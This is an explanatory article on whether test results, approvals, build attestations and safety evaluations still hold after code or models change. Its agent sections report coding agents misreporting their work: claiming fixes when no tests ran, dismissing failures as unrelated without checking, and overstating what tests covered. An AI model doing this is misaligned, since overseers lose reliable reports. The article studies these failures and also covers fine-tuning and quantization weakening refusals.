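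A test result can depend on what the program did earlier, even when the files are identical. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from zstd, a compression library. One version requested four bytes of memory the first time it decoded an empty frame and none after a warm-up. A check that it requests no memory would therefore fail on the first decode but pass after a warm-up.

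Watching what a test does is a more thorough way to find its dependencies. RTSLinux, by Celik, Vasic and colleagues (2017), observes the file and process requests that a test and all the programs it starts make to the operating system, so it can include data files and helper programs that don't appear in any import. File requests still wouldn't reveal a different date or a changed answer from a remote service.

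No key can make a flaky test's stored result reliable, because the test can both pass and fail on the same code. The inputs match, so the system reuses whichever result it stored. The system can only rerun such tests and keep all the outcomes.

### When it is safe to skip a test

Build systems have long faced the same choice, because they store compiled parts of a program and recompile only what a change affects. *LaForge* (2021) states that an incremental build should always produce the same output as a full one. *A model and framework for reliable build systems* (Coetzee, 2012) explains that one omitted dependency can break this rule, because the system may then reuse an out-of-date part. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) contrasts omitting a dependency with listing one that isn't real, which only causes unnecessary work. A developer who is unsure whether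 a fact matters should therefore include it in the key.

Regression test selection applies this idea to tests. It runs only the tests that a change could affect, and in effect reuses the last results of the others. A selection is safe if it includes every affected test. Ekstazi, a tool for Java, records which files each test uses and reruns the test if any of them has changed. Vasic, Parvez and colleagues (2017) evaluated a successor, Ekstazi#, which cut testing time by 43.7% on average in eleven open-source projects. In a large Microsoft project it saved 65.3%, on top of what the company's build system already saved by skipping tasks with unchanged dependencies.

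File-level selection works less well for Python, where importing one part of a package also runs the start-up code of the packages around it. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) found that a single test file imports 83% of a project's source files on average, so most edits appear to affect most tests. The paper's tool, NameRTS, instead links each test to every function or class whose name it uses, then repeats this for the names used in that code. It drops some of these links if earlier runs never used them.

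They compared three tools on 500 commits from ten projects. To find out which tests each commit really affected, they added markers to the changed functions and ran every test:

| Tool | Test files skipped | Testing time saved | Commits with no affected test skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NameRTS | 69.9% | 45.6% | 99.6% |
| BabelRTS | 28.4% | 22.0% | 76.6% |
| EkstaP, a cautious file-level tool | 7.4% | 3.1% | 100% |

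A perfect selection would have skipped 80.7% of the files. A high skip rate can be a sign of missed dependencies. BabelRTS skipped 97.6% of the test files of matplotlib, a plotting library, but was safe on only 14% of its commits because it searched for the source code in the wrong folder.

NameRTS was unsafe on two commits. In one, an earlier test had left data in shared memory, so a later test never called the function that would have revealed the dependency. In the other, an outside library called back into the project's code. The researchers excluded commits that didn't change Python source code, so the 99.6% doesn't show how often the tool would miss a changed data file or library version.

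According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), most coding-agent software relies on a language model to choose which regression tests are relevant. A wrong choice can hide a new fault or cause a good change to be rejected because of an unrelated test. *TDAD* (2026) instead has the agent search a text file, generated from the project's dependencies, for the tests that its change might break.

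A key also has to cover the right object. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) examined 48 updates to trained components. The updates left the training code unchanged, so using a digest of the source as the key voided no results. Using a digest of the trained weights voided every result that depended on an updated component. Neither digest distinguished updates that changed behavior from those that didn't.

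### Approvals of code that has since changed

A code review is evidence about the version the reviewer read. On GitHub, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, colleagues approve it, and someone merges it into the main branch. If the developer adds commits after the approval, the reviewer hasn't seen them. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that faulty or insecure code can reach the main branch this way.

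GitHub lets each project choose how to handle code that changes after approval. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes one option that dismisses approvals when new commits arrive, and another that requires someone other than the author of the latest push to approve it. With these settings, GitHub also dismisses an approval if the merge base introduces new changes. The merge base is the most recent commit shared by the pull request and the main branch, so a different base can change what the pull request would add.

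*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (GitHub, 2023) addressed two other gaps in approvals. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it, and GitHub rejects a manually prepared merge if its contents differ from the merge GitHub would make itself.

Dismissal applies to the whole pull request, so correcting a typo in the documentation voids the approval of a payment module. Assay can tie human approvals, like test results, to a module's dependency hash. The payment module's approval would then remain valid after the typo is corrected but lapse after an edit to code the module depends on.

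### Two changes that pass alone and fail together

*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) describes a case inspired by Jsoup, a Java library for web pages. The code made two calls to clean up whitespace when one was enough. One developer removed the first call and another removed the second, so each version still cleaned the whitespace once. The edits were on separate lines and merged without a warning, but the merged version didn't clean the whitespace at all, and a test failed.

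Each developer could have had fresh test results and approvals for exactly the code they wrote, but the merged code was a third version that neither had tested.

One remedy is to require every branch to include the latest main branch before it merges. GitHub's *Protected Branches Improvements* explains that this requirement catches incompatible changes that don't cause a merge conflict. But each merge makes all the other waiting branches out of date. If ten changes are waiting and every developer updates and retests after each merge, the team needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 test runs.

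A merge queue reduces this work by testing each change in the combination in which it will merge. As GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains, GitHub creates a temporary branch with the latest main branch, the changes ahead in the queue and the new change, and merges them once the required checks pass. With three changes, of which the second fails, the queue works like this:

| Change | First test | Outcome | Next step |
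|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | main + 1 | passes | merge |
| 2 | main + 1 + 2 | fails | leave the queue |
| 3 | main + 1 + 2 + 3 | void, since 2 won't merge | test main + 1 + 3 |

The only guarantee in GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* is that the combined code passes the required checks. If no test covers whitespace, the queue merges the two Jsoup changes without reporting a problem. Reviewers have read each change only separately, so the tests are the only evidence about the combination.

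*CI at Scale* (2025) finds that GitHub's queue and GitLab's similar merge trains waste work when changes fail often. Neither checks dependencies, so when a change fails, later changes must rerun their tests even if they are unrelated to it. A dependency hash could avoid some of these reruns. If change 2 edits only "search" and change 3 edits only "pricing", c(pricing) is the same with and without change 2, so the test result for "pricing" can be reused. Airbnb's Evergreen system already checks which changes conflict and tests independent ones in parallel.

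### What coding agents do with their test results

Agents usually run tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps that the study could check. But a test run doesn't verify edits made after it. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write physics simulations, describes two attempts with the same model. In Claude Code, the agent changed numerical settings after a failed run and never completed another run, while in Codex it reran the simulation after each edit and inspected the final images.

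A test command can also report success without running any tests. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied a project whose tests had moved to a new folder while the agents' instructions still named the old one. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one test command ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these as errors. The agents had passed the output to a second program that shortened it, so the reported success was that program's rather than the test command's. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. The agents usually recovered, and they fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, but a system that stored the first "success" would have kept a result from a command that ran no tests.

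Tests that do run may have nothing to do with the bug. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) saved the state of the code at each check an agent made and later replayed the check on the original, faulty code. If a check passes there too, it can show that the fix broke nothing else, but not that the bug is gone. In 643 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 46.0% of the passing checks they could compare gave no information about the bug. Among runs without feedback, 23.8% ended with only such checks in their favor. Telling the agent that its check also passed on the faulty code reduced this share by 7.8 percentage points more than a general reminder did, less than the ten points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect.

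### Fresh results that prove too little

Gao applied a strict freshness rule to 118 repair attempts by two small open models, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral. An attempt counted as supported only if the latest receipt for each of two named tests showed a pass and carried the digest of the final source code. Both tests also had to pass again after the agent finished. Thirty-three attempts met the rule, but some of those repairs were still wrong. The conditions varied too much to treat 33 out of 118 as a success rate.

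One case was in Django, a web framework. Programs often hold back output for efficiency, and "flushing" sends it at once. In Django's wrapper for command output, the flush command did nothing. Qwen changed the wrapper to flush after every write but left the flush command as it was. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and checks whether any flush has occurred. It passed because the writes themselves caused flushes. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and then gave the flush command, no flush followed. The repair also caused an error with outputs that can't flush, which had worked before.

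The receipt named the right code and test, so tighter binding wouldn't have helped. The test should have recorded which operation caused the flush.

In another Django task, four edits broke a function that the test program uses to start. The tests never began, so Gao recorded the result as unknown instead of failed, much like the "indeterminate" status in Jarmak's acceptance record. One of the four agents claimed to have fixed the problem anyway.

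Agents can also misreport sound evidence. In a separate experiment, models read test receipts and gave a verdict. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated facts and 11 others claimed more than the tests covered. A later agent that relies on the explanation instead of the verdict would inherit these errors.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's own tests predict an independent result. Ten agents each built 73 software features in two to ten stages, extending their earlier code each time. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never learned the results.

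| Situation at the end of a stage | Stages that passed the hidden tests for new behavior |
|---|---|
| all stages | 50.4% |
| the agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| the agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| the last run passed, but the previous stage had failed the hidden tests | 24.5% |

A passing run was therefore weak evidence that the stage was correct. Agents often tested their own misreading of the specification. Even when their tests addressed every requirement, only 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests. The hidden tests seem to have been fair, since in a sample of 60 disagreements every expected result had a basis in the specifications or the existing code.

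Passing the newest tests didn't show that the older parts worked. Of 273 runs that passed the last stage, 69 failed when the researchers tested the whole feature on the final code.

When their own tests failed, agents usually explained the failure away. In 321 of 367 such stages, the agent called the failure unrelated or said it had existed before. It had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of the 321. That run is cheap, and storing both results with the digests of the two versions would let a reviewer interpret them:

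| Before the change | After the change | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| fail | pass | the change fixed what this test detects |
| pass | pass | the change didn't break what this test detects |
| pass | fail | the change probably caused the failure |
| fail | fail | the failure is older than the change |

The agent may have caused an older failure itself. Errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the later stages that failed, so an agent that finds "fail" in both columns should check its earlier work before it continues.

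## Signed attestations from build to deployment

A team can test and approve commit A and still not know whether the program it is about to deploy came from A. Most programs go through a build, which turns source code into a package that computers can run. The package has a different digest from the commit, so a deployment service can't match the two by digest. It also needs a record from whoever ran the build that links the two digests. Specialists in software supply-chain security, the protection of software on its way from authors to users, have developed standard formats for these records.

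### The parts of an attestation

An ordinary signature on a package doesn't include its meaning. It could mean that the signer built the package or that the package is ready for release. According to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, the signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning beforehand and use a separate set of keys for each meaning.

An attestation puts the claim inside the signed data. SLSA recommends the format of in-toto, an open-source project. A simplified build record for a shop's program might look like this:

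```
payloadType:  in-toto statement
payload:
  subject:        shop.tar.gz, sha256 9d2e…
  predicateType:  SLSA build provenance, version 1
  predicate:
    builder:               build service
    buildType:             release workflow
    externalParameters:    repository "shop", branch "main"
    resolvedDependencies:  commit a41f…
signatures:   build service's key, over the type and the payload
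```

An attestation's subject is what the claim is about, and its predicate is the claim itself. The predicate type defines how to interpret the claim, so that a verifier doesn't mistake a test report for a build record. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* describes the outer layer, which holds the encoded payload, its type and the signatures.

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match subjects only by digest, and the file name is optional. A record for one shop.tar.gz therefore doesn't cover a different file with the same name. If a subject lists digests from several hash functions, one match is enough. The producer and verifier have to agree on which functions to accept, because a different file could pass verification by matching on an outdated one.

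### Making one step's output the next step's input

A single attestation covers one step. The original in-toto design, which Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *In-Toto*, applied to 30 past supply-chain compromises, joins the steps together. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files that must pass between them. As Wiz's *in-toto Tutorial* describes, each step then produces a signed record of its command, input files and output files. For the deployment of commit A, the records might be:

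| Step | Signer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | code host | none | source a41f |
| Test | test service | source a41f | report 77c0 |
| Build | build service | source a41f | package 9d2e |
| Deploy | deployment service | package 9d2e, report 77c0 | running program |

For every file f that the layout passes from step i to step j, the verifier checks that

```
digest of f in the outputs of i = digest of f in the inputs of j
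```

Suppose a file changes on the build machine after the tests, so that the build's input is c803. All the signatures are still valid and the test report is still true, but c803 doesn't match the a41f that the reviewers approved, so the verifier refuses the package.

The comparison covers only what happens between steps, so it can miss tampering within a step. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA uses as an example, the attacker compromised the build platform and added malicious code during each build. A compromised platform can record the correct source and the digest of the altered package, making the chain look complete. Trusting the chain therefore requires trusting the service that signs for each step.

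### What a verifier has to compare

In SLSA, provenance is a record of how an artifact was made, and the build levels describe how hard that record is to falsify. At level 1, the record exists. At level 2, the build platform's own control software generates and signs the record, so the project's build script can't determine its contents. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and from the signing key.

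A genuine provenance record has no effect until someone compares it with the package and with a set of expectations. Each comparison excludes a different mistake:

| What to compare | What could pass without the comparison |
|---|---|
| signature and builder | a record from a platform that the verifier doesn't trust |
| subject and the package's digest | a package that someone altered after the build |
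| source repository | a package built from an unofficial copy of the project |
| build type and outside parameters | a debug build, or one with unexpected compiler settings |
| commit | a different version of the same project |

The first four rows are in SLSA's minimum list. The commit is not, although the record usually includes it among the build's dependencies. A package from last month, built from the right branch by the right service, would pass all four comparisons. They show that a package is an official product of the project, while an approval of commit A covers one version. For the approval to count, the deployment service has to check that

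```
package to deploy = subject of the build record               (9d2e)
commit in the build record = commit in the test result
                           = commit in the approval            (a41f)
```

The verifier also has to check that the signer is authorized to sign for the builder. In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign records for its own build service but not for Google's. The verifier should refuse when it finds unknown parameters, because nobody has judged whether they are harmless.

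SLSA lets a build script report the digest of its output, so a script can report the digest of a package it did not build. If the script belongs to an unofficial project, the record lists that project as the source, and the verifier rejects the record. The false report gives no advantage, because the script could instead have copied the official package and output it unchanged.

Build platforms that save compiled parts for later builds must choose a key to identify each part, as with stored test results. SLSA gives the example of a cache that identifies a compiled part only by the digest of its source file. A build with ordinary compiler settings could then receive a part that an earlier build had compiled with dangerous settings, and the provenance would show nothing unusual. The key should cover every input, including the settings and the compiler.

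### Connecting the review to the merged code

Build provenance begins with a commit and doesn't show how the commit got into the repository. SLSA (2025) added a source track to cover this step in version 1.2, released in November 2025. Level 2 requires a reliable history and signed source provenance, level 3 requires the source system to enforce the project's rules continuously, and level 4 requires review by two people.

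Merging approved changes in batches is one reason the source system needs its own records. Each change's digest is different after the system combines it with the others, and nobody can review the combined version in advance. SLSA requires the source system to attest that the merged code is exactly what results from applying the approved changes in order.

Reviewing a change as a whole may also miss some of its parts. If one commit adds a file and the next removes it, the reviewer sees no difference, but the first commit stays in the project's history and people can still build from it. SLSA's remedy is to combine the reviewed change into a single new commit, so that the history contains only what the reviewer saw.

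Someone who controls both a robot account and a personal one could get around the two-person rule by writing a change with one and approving it with the other. SLSA suggests barring robots from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviews for changes that involve them. A developer who directs a coding agent is in the same position, so the developer's approval of the agent's code shouldn't count as a second person's approval.

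### Summaries that outlive their policy

Checking every record for a package and its dependencies takes work, and some companies don't want to publish the details of their builds. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary attestation. A verifier checks the records against a policy and signs a short result such as "passed, build level 3". A deployment service that trusts the verifier can rely on this summary without seeing the records.

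The summary has fields for most of what the service would need to know, but the service doesn't have to check them all:

| Field | In the summary | Must the service check it? |
|---|---|---|
| digest of the package | required | yes |
| identity of the verifier | required | yes |
| the resource, meaning where the package should come from | required | yes |
| result and level | required | yes |
| address of the policy | required | no |
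| digest of the policy | recommended | no |
| time of verification | optional | no |

The resource field lets the service detect a mismatch that the digest can't reveal. A package registry might deliver the wrong package together with that package's own genuine summary, in which case the digest, signature and result would all be correct. The service can detect the error only by comparing the resource field with the package it requested, not the one it received.

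The last three rows allow a summary to go stale. Suppose a policy required one reviewer on Monday and has required two since Tuesday. Monday's summary for a package with one reviewer is still genuine, its result is still "passed", and the policy's address hasn't changed. The deployment service needs the policy's digest or the time to detect that the verifier applied an older version. SLSA required the time in an earlier version of the format.

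A team that cares about the current policy should require the policy digest and compare it, which SLSA permits as an additional check. If the summary is outdated, a verifier that kept the original records can check them against the new policy and sign a new summary without anyone rebuilding the package.

### Names that move

People prefer names such as "version 1.2" to digests, so someone has to keep track of what each name refers to. In Git, the most common system for storing code, a version name is usually a tag, which a project's maintainers can move to another commit unless the code host prevents it.

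In March 2025 an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, a small program that more than 23,000 software projects used in their automated builds. According to the public advisory, CVE-2025-30066, the attacker moved existing version tags to a malicious commit that exposed secrets in the projects' build logs. The failure was in the link between tag and commit, so projects that had specified an earlier commit by its digest continued to get the code they had chosen.

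SLSA addresses this by having the source system refuse changes to protected tags. Users can also specify digests themselves, but they must then update each digest to receive a security fix. Attestations can include names without relying on them. In SLSA's example of a source summary, the subject is a commit's digest, and the branches containing that commit appear only as annotations.

A tool for SLSA's source track signed statements that a project's branch protection, the rules for changing its main branch, was on when someone merged code. Boost Security's *Split-Second Side Doors* reports that the tool inferred this from a timestamp that didn't reflect every change to the settings. The signatures were sound, but the tool had not established that the protection was on. GitHub has since corrected the timestamp.

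### Correct provenance for malicious code

None of these comparisons detects code that was malicious when written. SLSA cites SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with repository access added a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. A build of that commit would have had correct provenance, with the official repository, the expected builder and a matching digest.

Review by a second person might have caught the change. But SLSA, by its own account, doesn't address reviewers who approve without reading, reviewers who conspire with the author, or harmful code that looks harmless. It also doesn't address companies that intend to harm their users, though provenance may force the harmful code into a public repository where others can find it. A package's SLSA level doesn't cover its dependencies, which need their own provenance.

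### What update systems learned about old signatures

A provenance record of how version 1.4 of a program was built will be as true next year as it is today, and SLSA's format contains no expiry date. If 1.4 has a security flaw that 1.5 fixes, a computer that checks only the signature and provenance will still install 1.4, because both remain valid.

Designers of software updaters met this problem early. Justin Cappos, one of the designers of in-toto, had previously worked on The Update Framework (TUF), a design for update systems that stay safe even if an attacker controls the download server or steals some of the signing keys. It deals with three ways in which old but genuine data can mislead a client:

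| Attack | What the client receives | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | an older release with its original signatures | a version number lower than one the client has already seen |
| Freeze | the same list of releases again and again | the list's expiry date |
| Mix-and-match | files from different releases that never belonged together | a signed snapshot of which versions belong together |

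TUF divides this work among several signed files. The targets file lists the digest of every package. The snapshot file lists the current version of each targets file, since a large project may have several. The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, so the project must re-sign it often, perhaps daily. A client starts with the timestamp file, follows it to the snapshot and then to the targets, and rejects any file with a lower version number than the last one it accepted.

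If the timestamp file lasts one day, a freeze can hide version 1.5 for about a day before the client can tell that its information is out of date. A newly installed client has no earlier version numbers to compare, so at first it relies on the expiry dates alone. TUF also uses different keys for different files. The project uses the timestamp key so often that the key has to be on a connected server. Someone who steals only that key can make old data look current but can't add new software.

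Approvals for agents have the same three problems. A deployment service might check a local copy of the list of withdrawn approvals. If the copy stops updating, the service may keep accepting approvals that have since been withdrawn. An expiry date on the list lets the service refuse them once its copy is out of date. Restoring a backup can cause a rollback by bringing back an earlier list. Mix-and-match resembles the support ticket whose valid approval and current version came from two different approvals. In both cases every part is genuine, but the verifier needs a signed statement of which parts belong together.

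### Reports about a running machine

The attestations so far describe files, while remote attestation describes a running machine, including the software it started with and its configuration. A deployment service might require such a report before it accepts decisions from an approval gateway on another computer, since a modified gateway could sign anything.

RFC 9334, an IETF document from 2023, defines the roles. The machine produces signed evidence, usually with the help of a protected chip. A verifier compares the evidence with known good values and issues a result. The relying party, here the deployment service, uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine.

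A timestamp, a nonce or an epoch number can show that evidence is fresh, but the verifier's result needs to be fresh too. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the machine obtains a result from the verifier and takes it to the relying party. A nonce exchanged between the machine and the verifier shows that the evidence was fresh when the verifier judged it, but the machine could present the result a week later, so the result needs its own expiry date or nonce. In the background-check model, the relying party passes the evidence to the verifier and gets the result back during the same exchange.

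RFC 9334 also notes that the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. Even fresh evidence describes the machine at an earlier moment, so the TOCTOU gap remains.

A fresh, genuine report may also describe a different machine from the one the deployment service is connected to. To tie the report to the connection, the machine can include in the signed evidence a digest of the public key it uses for that connection. The service then checks that the other side holds the matching secret key. Later IETF drafts build this into TLS, the protocol for secure connections, and some tie the report to values that exist only in the current session. This is stricter because a key can be used for many connections and might leak.

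### Signed records of agent actions

A build normally finishes before anyone relies on its attestation, but an agent can plan, act and produce a record within one run. The record can prevent a harmful action only if the software creates it before the action and the enforcement point waits for it.

*Proof of Execution* (PoE) creates some of its records before the action. A gateway signs a decision to allow or deny each step under the execution contract. Only one component, the effector, holds the credentials for making lasting changes. Before each change, the effector sends a description of it to a recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgment. After the run, a validator checks the whole history and issues a certificate, which a scheduler can require before starting the next piece of work.

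The validator checks for revocation as of the time the recorder assigned to the event, but the change happens slightly later. The validator therefore misses any revocation between those two times, as with the reservations in Santos-Grueiro's design.

The paper proves a limit on how often a run could break the rules and still pass validation. If ε stands for the probability of each kind of failure,

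```
P(run breaks a rule but passes) ≤ negligible + ε(unrecorded change)
                                  + ε(undeclared input) + ε(faulty clock)
```

The negligible part is the chance of a forged signature or a hash collision. The other three depend on how well an organization runs the system. For example, if another program obtains the effector's credentials, it can make changes that never enter the record, and checking signatures will not reveal them. The result also assumes that the gateway and the recorder are sound. It applies to the contract as written, so if the contract permits a harmful action, that action still receives a valid certificate.

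In tests of a prototype on one computer, PoE added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. That was 66% of the time for a single short tool call and 4.4% for a batch of 50 calls in parallel. The researchers also inserted faults in two sets of 10,000 trials, one with writes that had skipped the gateway and one with altered histories. The validator rejected every faulty history and none of the sound ones, which the researchers note follows from the design. The trials measured only detection, because the validator examines a history after the fact. By then, a real write that skipped the gateway would already have taken effect, and only the effector's exclusive hold on the credentials could have stopped it.

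Other records are made after the action but can still be used to hold back a later one. Patchwork, a small tool for coding agents, creates an in-toto statement about the agent's session after each successful commit and ties it to the commit's digest. It can't prevent the commit, but a team could refuse to merge or deploy commits that lack a satisfactory statement. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for paid work. Agents and outside services collect evidence during the work, and several verifiers then judge whether it fulfilled the agreement. The system combines their judgments into a decision and issues a payment instruction. The instruction stays provisional until confidence in the decision is high enough, the system has settled any conflicts between verifiers, and the time for appeals is over. Any significant payment requires evidence at least as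 strong as the agreement specifies. If an agent books flights for the wrong week, for example, the system can withhold the agent's fee.

| Record | When the software creates it | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| PoE's gateway decision and sealed event | before the change | the change |
| PoE's certificate | after the run | the next piece of work |
| Patchwork's session statement | after the commit | a merge or deployment that requires it |
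| RAILS's decision | after the work | the final payment |

Someone who reads an approval in a log may not be able to tell whether it could have stopped anything. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (PCAA), adds this information to the record. Each action gets a certificate that follows it through five points: the initial check, the opening of the record, the assumptions behind the action, the approval and the outcome. The certificate also classifies the approval:

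| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pre-execution gate | PCAA or an attached control could pause the action before it had any effect |
| delegated runtime control | another control system enforced the decision, and PCAA recorded it |
| runtime controlled | the action ran under the agent software's own control, with no firm stop for review |
| observe only | the evidence arrived after the action, or after the agent had given up |

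Blocked actions get a certificate too, so a reviewer can distinguish a refusal from a missing log entry.

Wang tested PCAA on 24 example actions, running each in four kinds of agent software, for 96 cases. In each case, the system had to allow the action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. PCAA chose the intended response in all 96, compared with 56 for a set of fixed rules and 36 for a single risk score. The cases aren't public, and Wang cautions that a perfect score on them doesn't mean the problem is solved. The four versions of each action are closely related, so they provide less evidence than 96 separate actions would.

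PCAA chose correctly in 84 cases without facts about the action's destination, such as whether it was public and whose account the agent used, and in 88 without the approval classes. Removing the component that protects the record's integrity changed no decisions, but it left every record without a stable digest for later comparison. That component therefore helps people check an action afterwards but plays no part in stopping it.

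On average, PCAA had only 52% of the expected receipts from the agent software. Wang attributes this to the mix of software in the test, some of which reports an action only after it is over.

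## Safety evaluations of a model that has since changed

A company usually relies on a safety evaluation, such as a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, to judge whether an AI model is safe enough to release. The release is the action, and the evaluation is the evidence for it. Unlike a payment, a release goes on for months, so the evidence has to apply to the model people are using today as well as the one the company launched.

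People usually report a result under the model's name, but the result depends on everything that the testers used:

| What the testers used | How it might change later | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| weights, the numbers a model learns in training | a customer trains the model further on its own data | digest of the weight files |
| system prompt, the operator's standing instructions | a new product needs new instructions | digest of the text |
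| tools | the agent gains access to email | digest of the definitions, and the permissions |
| harness | an update adds memory or sub-agents | version and configuration |
| safeguards, such as filters on answers | the company loosens a filter that blocks too much | versions and thresholds |
| sampling settings, such as how randomly the model picks words | an operator allows longer reasoning | the values |
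| intended use | an internal assistant opens to the public | users and tasks |

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly, to mean everything a model needs but doesn't supply itself. It also points out that harnesses reassemble or extend the prompt and tools during a run. A digest of the prompt file may therefore not match what the model received, so testers should record the text the harness sent.

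### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that it can remove a model's safety training even when the examples contain nothing harmful, and that most well-meaning developers probably don't know this.

*SafeGene* (2026) measured the effect in five model families. On average across three safety benchmarks, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time against the original models and 39.9% of the time against the fine-tuned ones. The paper's add-on for restoring safety lowered the fine-tuned models' figure to 28.4% and left accuracy on the new tasks almost unchanged. The original models' results therefore understated the fine-tuned models' vulnerability without the add-on and overstated it with the add-on.

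Some abilities survive fine-tuning better than others. *DataShield* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply. A test of whether a model recognizes harmful requests might therefore give the same result after fine-tuning, while a test of whether it refuses them would not.

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can also depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion weights that was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful answers than the initial model on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but more on BeaverTails-Intent. Fraser and colleagues also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly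 different safety results. A single good result for one fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the next version.

### After quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Companies often treat the result as the same model. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refused requests from a set of 250 harmless ones. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 18.6% at the original 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits.

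Those averages combine large changes in opposite directions. At 4 bits, needless refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 points in a larger model from the same series. Two other models also changed significantly. No change at 8 bits was statistically significant, and the largest was 3.6 points.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found larger differences between models than between precisions. At 16 bits, five models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a wider range than any change from quantization. But two of the five became substantially less safe at 4 bits. The choice of model therefore matters more than the choice of precision, but anyone who has already chosen a model still needs a result for the version they will run.

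A model's refusal rate can also stay level while its answers to individual requests change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the cache, the working memory in which a model keeps intermediate results for the text so far, and gave each model 320 harmful requests. These are some of the results:

| Model | Bits in the cache | Refused before | Refused after | Earlier refusals that turned into compliance |
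|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 65.3% | 76.6% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.9% | 32.8% | 56.6% |

Mixtral refused 120 requests before the change and 115 after it, which looks like almost no difference. But it now complied with 40 of the 120, and it refused 35 others that it had previously answered:

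```
refusals after = 120 − 40 + 35 = 115
changed answers = 40 + 35 = 75 of 320, or 23%
```

A digest of the weights wouldn't reveal any of this, because compressing the cache leaves the weights alone.

Some of these reversals may not be due to quantization. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety judgments changed with the random seed or the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks words. It also notes that earlier audits of refusals never compared quantization with other, equally large changes to the weights. A useful control is to run the original model twice and count how many answers change.

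### With a different prompt or harness

Developers can change how safely a model behaves without changing the model itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study in which longer chains of reasoning reduced safety across 13 models, and another in which researchers searched for safer arrangements of several agents and improved safety by 79.4%. In its own experiment, six models received largely the same questions, first directly and then through three kinds of harness. Each harness had its own internal prompts, so a difference in the results can be attributed only to the harness and its prompts together.

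*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) concludes from tests of scientific agents that evaluating the underlying model should not replace evaluating the agent. Companies already retest a model's capabilities when they put it in a new harness, and the paper argues that they should retest its safety too. Some agents that don't refuse a harmful request still fail to help because of technical errors. Those errors will probably become less common as models improve, so a low rate of successful harm today may not last even with the same harness. The researchers don't yet know which parts of a harness cause the changes in safety.

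Testing every combination would take many runs. *HarnessRisk* (2026) ran 128 cases three times in each of 14 model-harness pairings, for a total of 5,376 runs. Testing each pairing with just two system prompts and two levels of precision would have required four times as many.

### Checking which model a service runs

Customers usually reach a model over the internet and see only its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model for all requests or a random share of them. An evaluation of the advertised model is then weak evidence about the answers customers receive.

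An outsider with a copy of the tested model can compare its answers with the service's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test based on ranks. In simplified form, the tester collects m answers to a prompt from the local copy and one from the service, scores them all by how expected each would be from the local copy, and calculates

```
u = (local answers that score below the service's answer) / m
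```

If the service runs the same model in the same way, the values of u for many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, either the model or the way the service runs it is different.

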